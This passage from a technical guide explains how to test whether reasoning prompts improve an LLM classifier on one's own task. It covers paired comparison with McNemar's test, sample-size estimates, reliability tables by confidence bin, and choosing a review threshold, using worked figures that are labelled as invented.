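The model's confidence before reasoning was usually close to its confidence afterwards. On the new question sets, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. If the early confidence is this close to the final one, it could help decide which texts need reasoning, but it estimates the chance of success with reasoning, not how much reasoning would improve that chance. An easy text and a text that the model can label only by reasoning might both get 0.9. CALIBER has been shown to work only on mathematics and question answering, so its value for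 classification is unknown.

### Testing one's own task

The test starts with a random sample of the texts that the system will handle, labelled by people who follow the rules that will apply in use. The same model then labels every text twice, once directly and once with reasoning, and one saves each label with its confidence. It is also worth running the reasoning prompt a second time to see how many labels change by chance.

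Comparing the labels text by text makes the most of the sample. Here is an invented result for 2,000 texts:

| | Reasoned label right | Reasoned label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct label right** | 1,580 | 80 |
| **Direct label wrong** | 120 | 220 |

Direct answering is right on 1,660 texts, or 83%, and reasoning on 1,700, or 85%. Only the 200 texts on which exactly one label is right bear on the difference. If neither prompt were better, they would split about evenly, and the usual test statistic (McNemar's) is

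$$z = \frac{120 - 80}{\sqrt{120 + 80}} = 2.83$$

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The estimated gain is 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6 to 3.4. For macro-F1, one can use a paired bootstrap, as Ibrahim and Zaki did. It resamples the texts many times, with replacement, and recalculates the difference between the two scores each time.

The sample size depends on the true gain $\delta$ and on $d$, the share of texts on which exactly one of the two labels is right. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the standard approximation is

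$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

This assumes that the texts are independent of each other and that both prompts label all of them. For a gain of two points, $\delta$ is 0.02:

| Share of texts on which exactly one label is right | Labelled texts needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 980 |
| 10% | about 1,960 |
| 20% | about 3,920 |

A pilot of a few hundred texts gives a rough value for $d$. Using different texts for each prompt would require far more data than pairing, about 6,000 texts per prompt to tell 80% accuracy from 82%. With 500 paired texts and $d$ at 10%, the test would be likely to detect only a gain of about four points or more.

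A reliability table then sets out the confidence bins behind the ECE, and adding the accuracy of the reasoned labels shows where reasoning helps. These invented figures describe the same 2,000 texts:

| Confidence in the direct label | Texts | Mean confidence | Direct accuracy (%) | Accuracy after reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1,200 | 0.97 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 500 | 0.81 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
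| 0.5 to 0.7 | 300 | 0.60 | 52.3 | 62.0 |

The model is slightly overconfident in every group, with an ECE of about 0.04. Reasoning helps most in the bottom group. Using it only there, on 15% of the texts, would raise overall accuracy from 83.0% to 84.5%, most of the two-point gain from using it on every text. Using it on the middle group as well would raise accuracy to 85.2%, slightly more than using it on every text. The confidence of labels produced with reasoning needs a separate table.

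The last check uses the threshold that the system will apply. If the system will accept labels above 0.9 without review, one should look at the 94% accuracy in the top group and decide whether 6% errors are acceptable. If it must keep false alarms at or below 1%, the sample needs enough negative cases to measure that rate precisely. With 1,000 safe texts, a measured false positive rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.3 points, and with 5,000 texts it is 0.14 points. One should choose the threshold on half of the sample and measure its performance on the other half, because a threshold tends to look best on the texts used to choose it. One should repeat the test when the model version or the set of labels changes.
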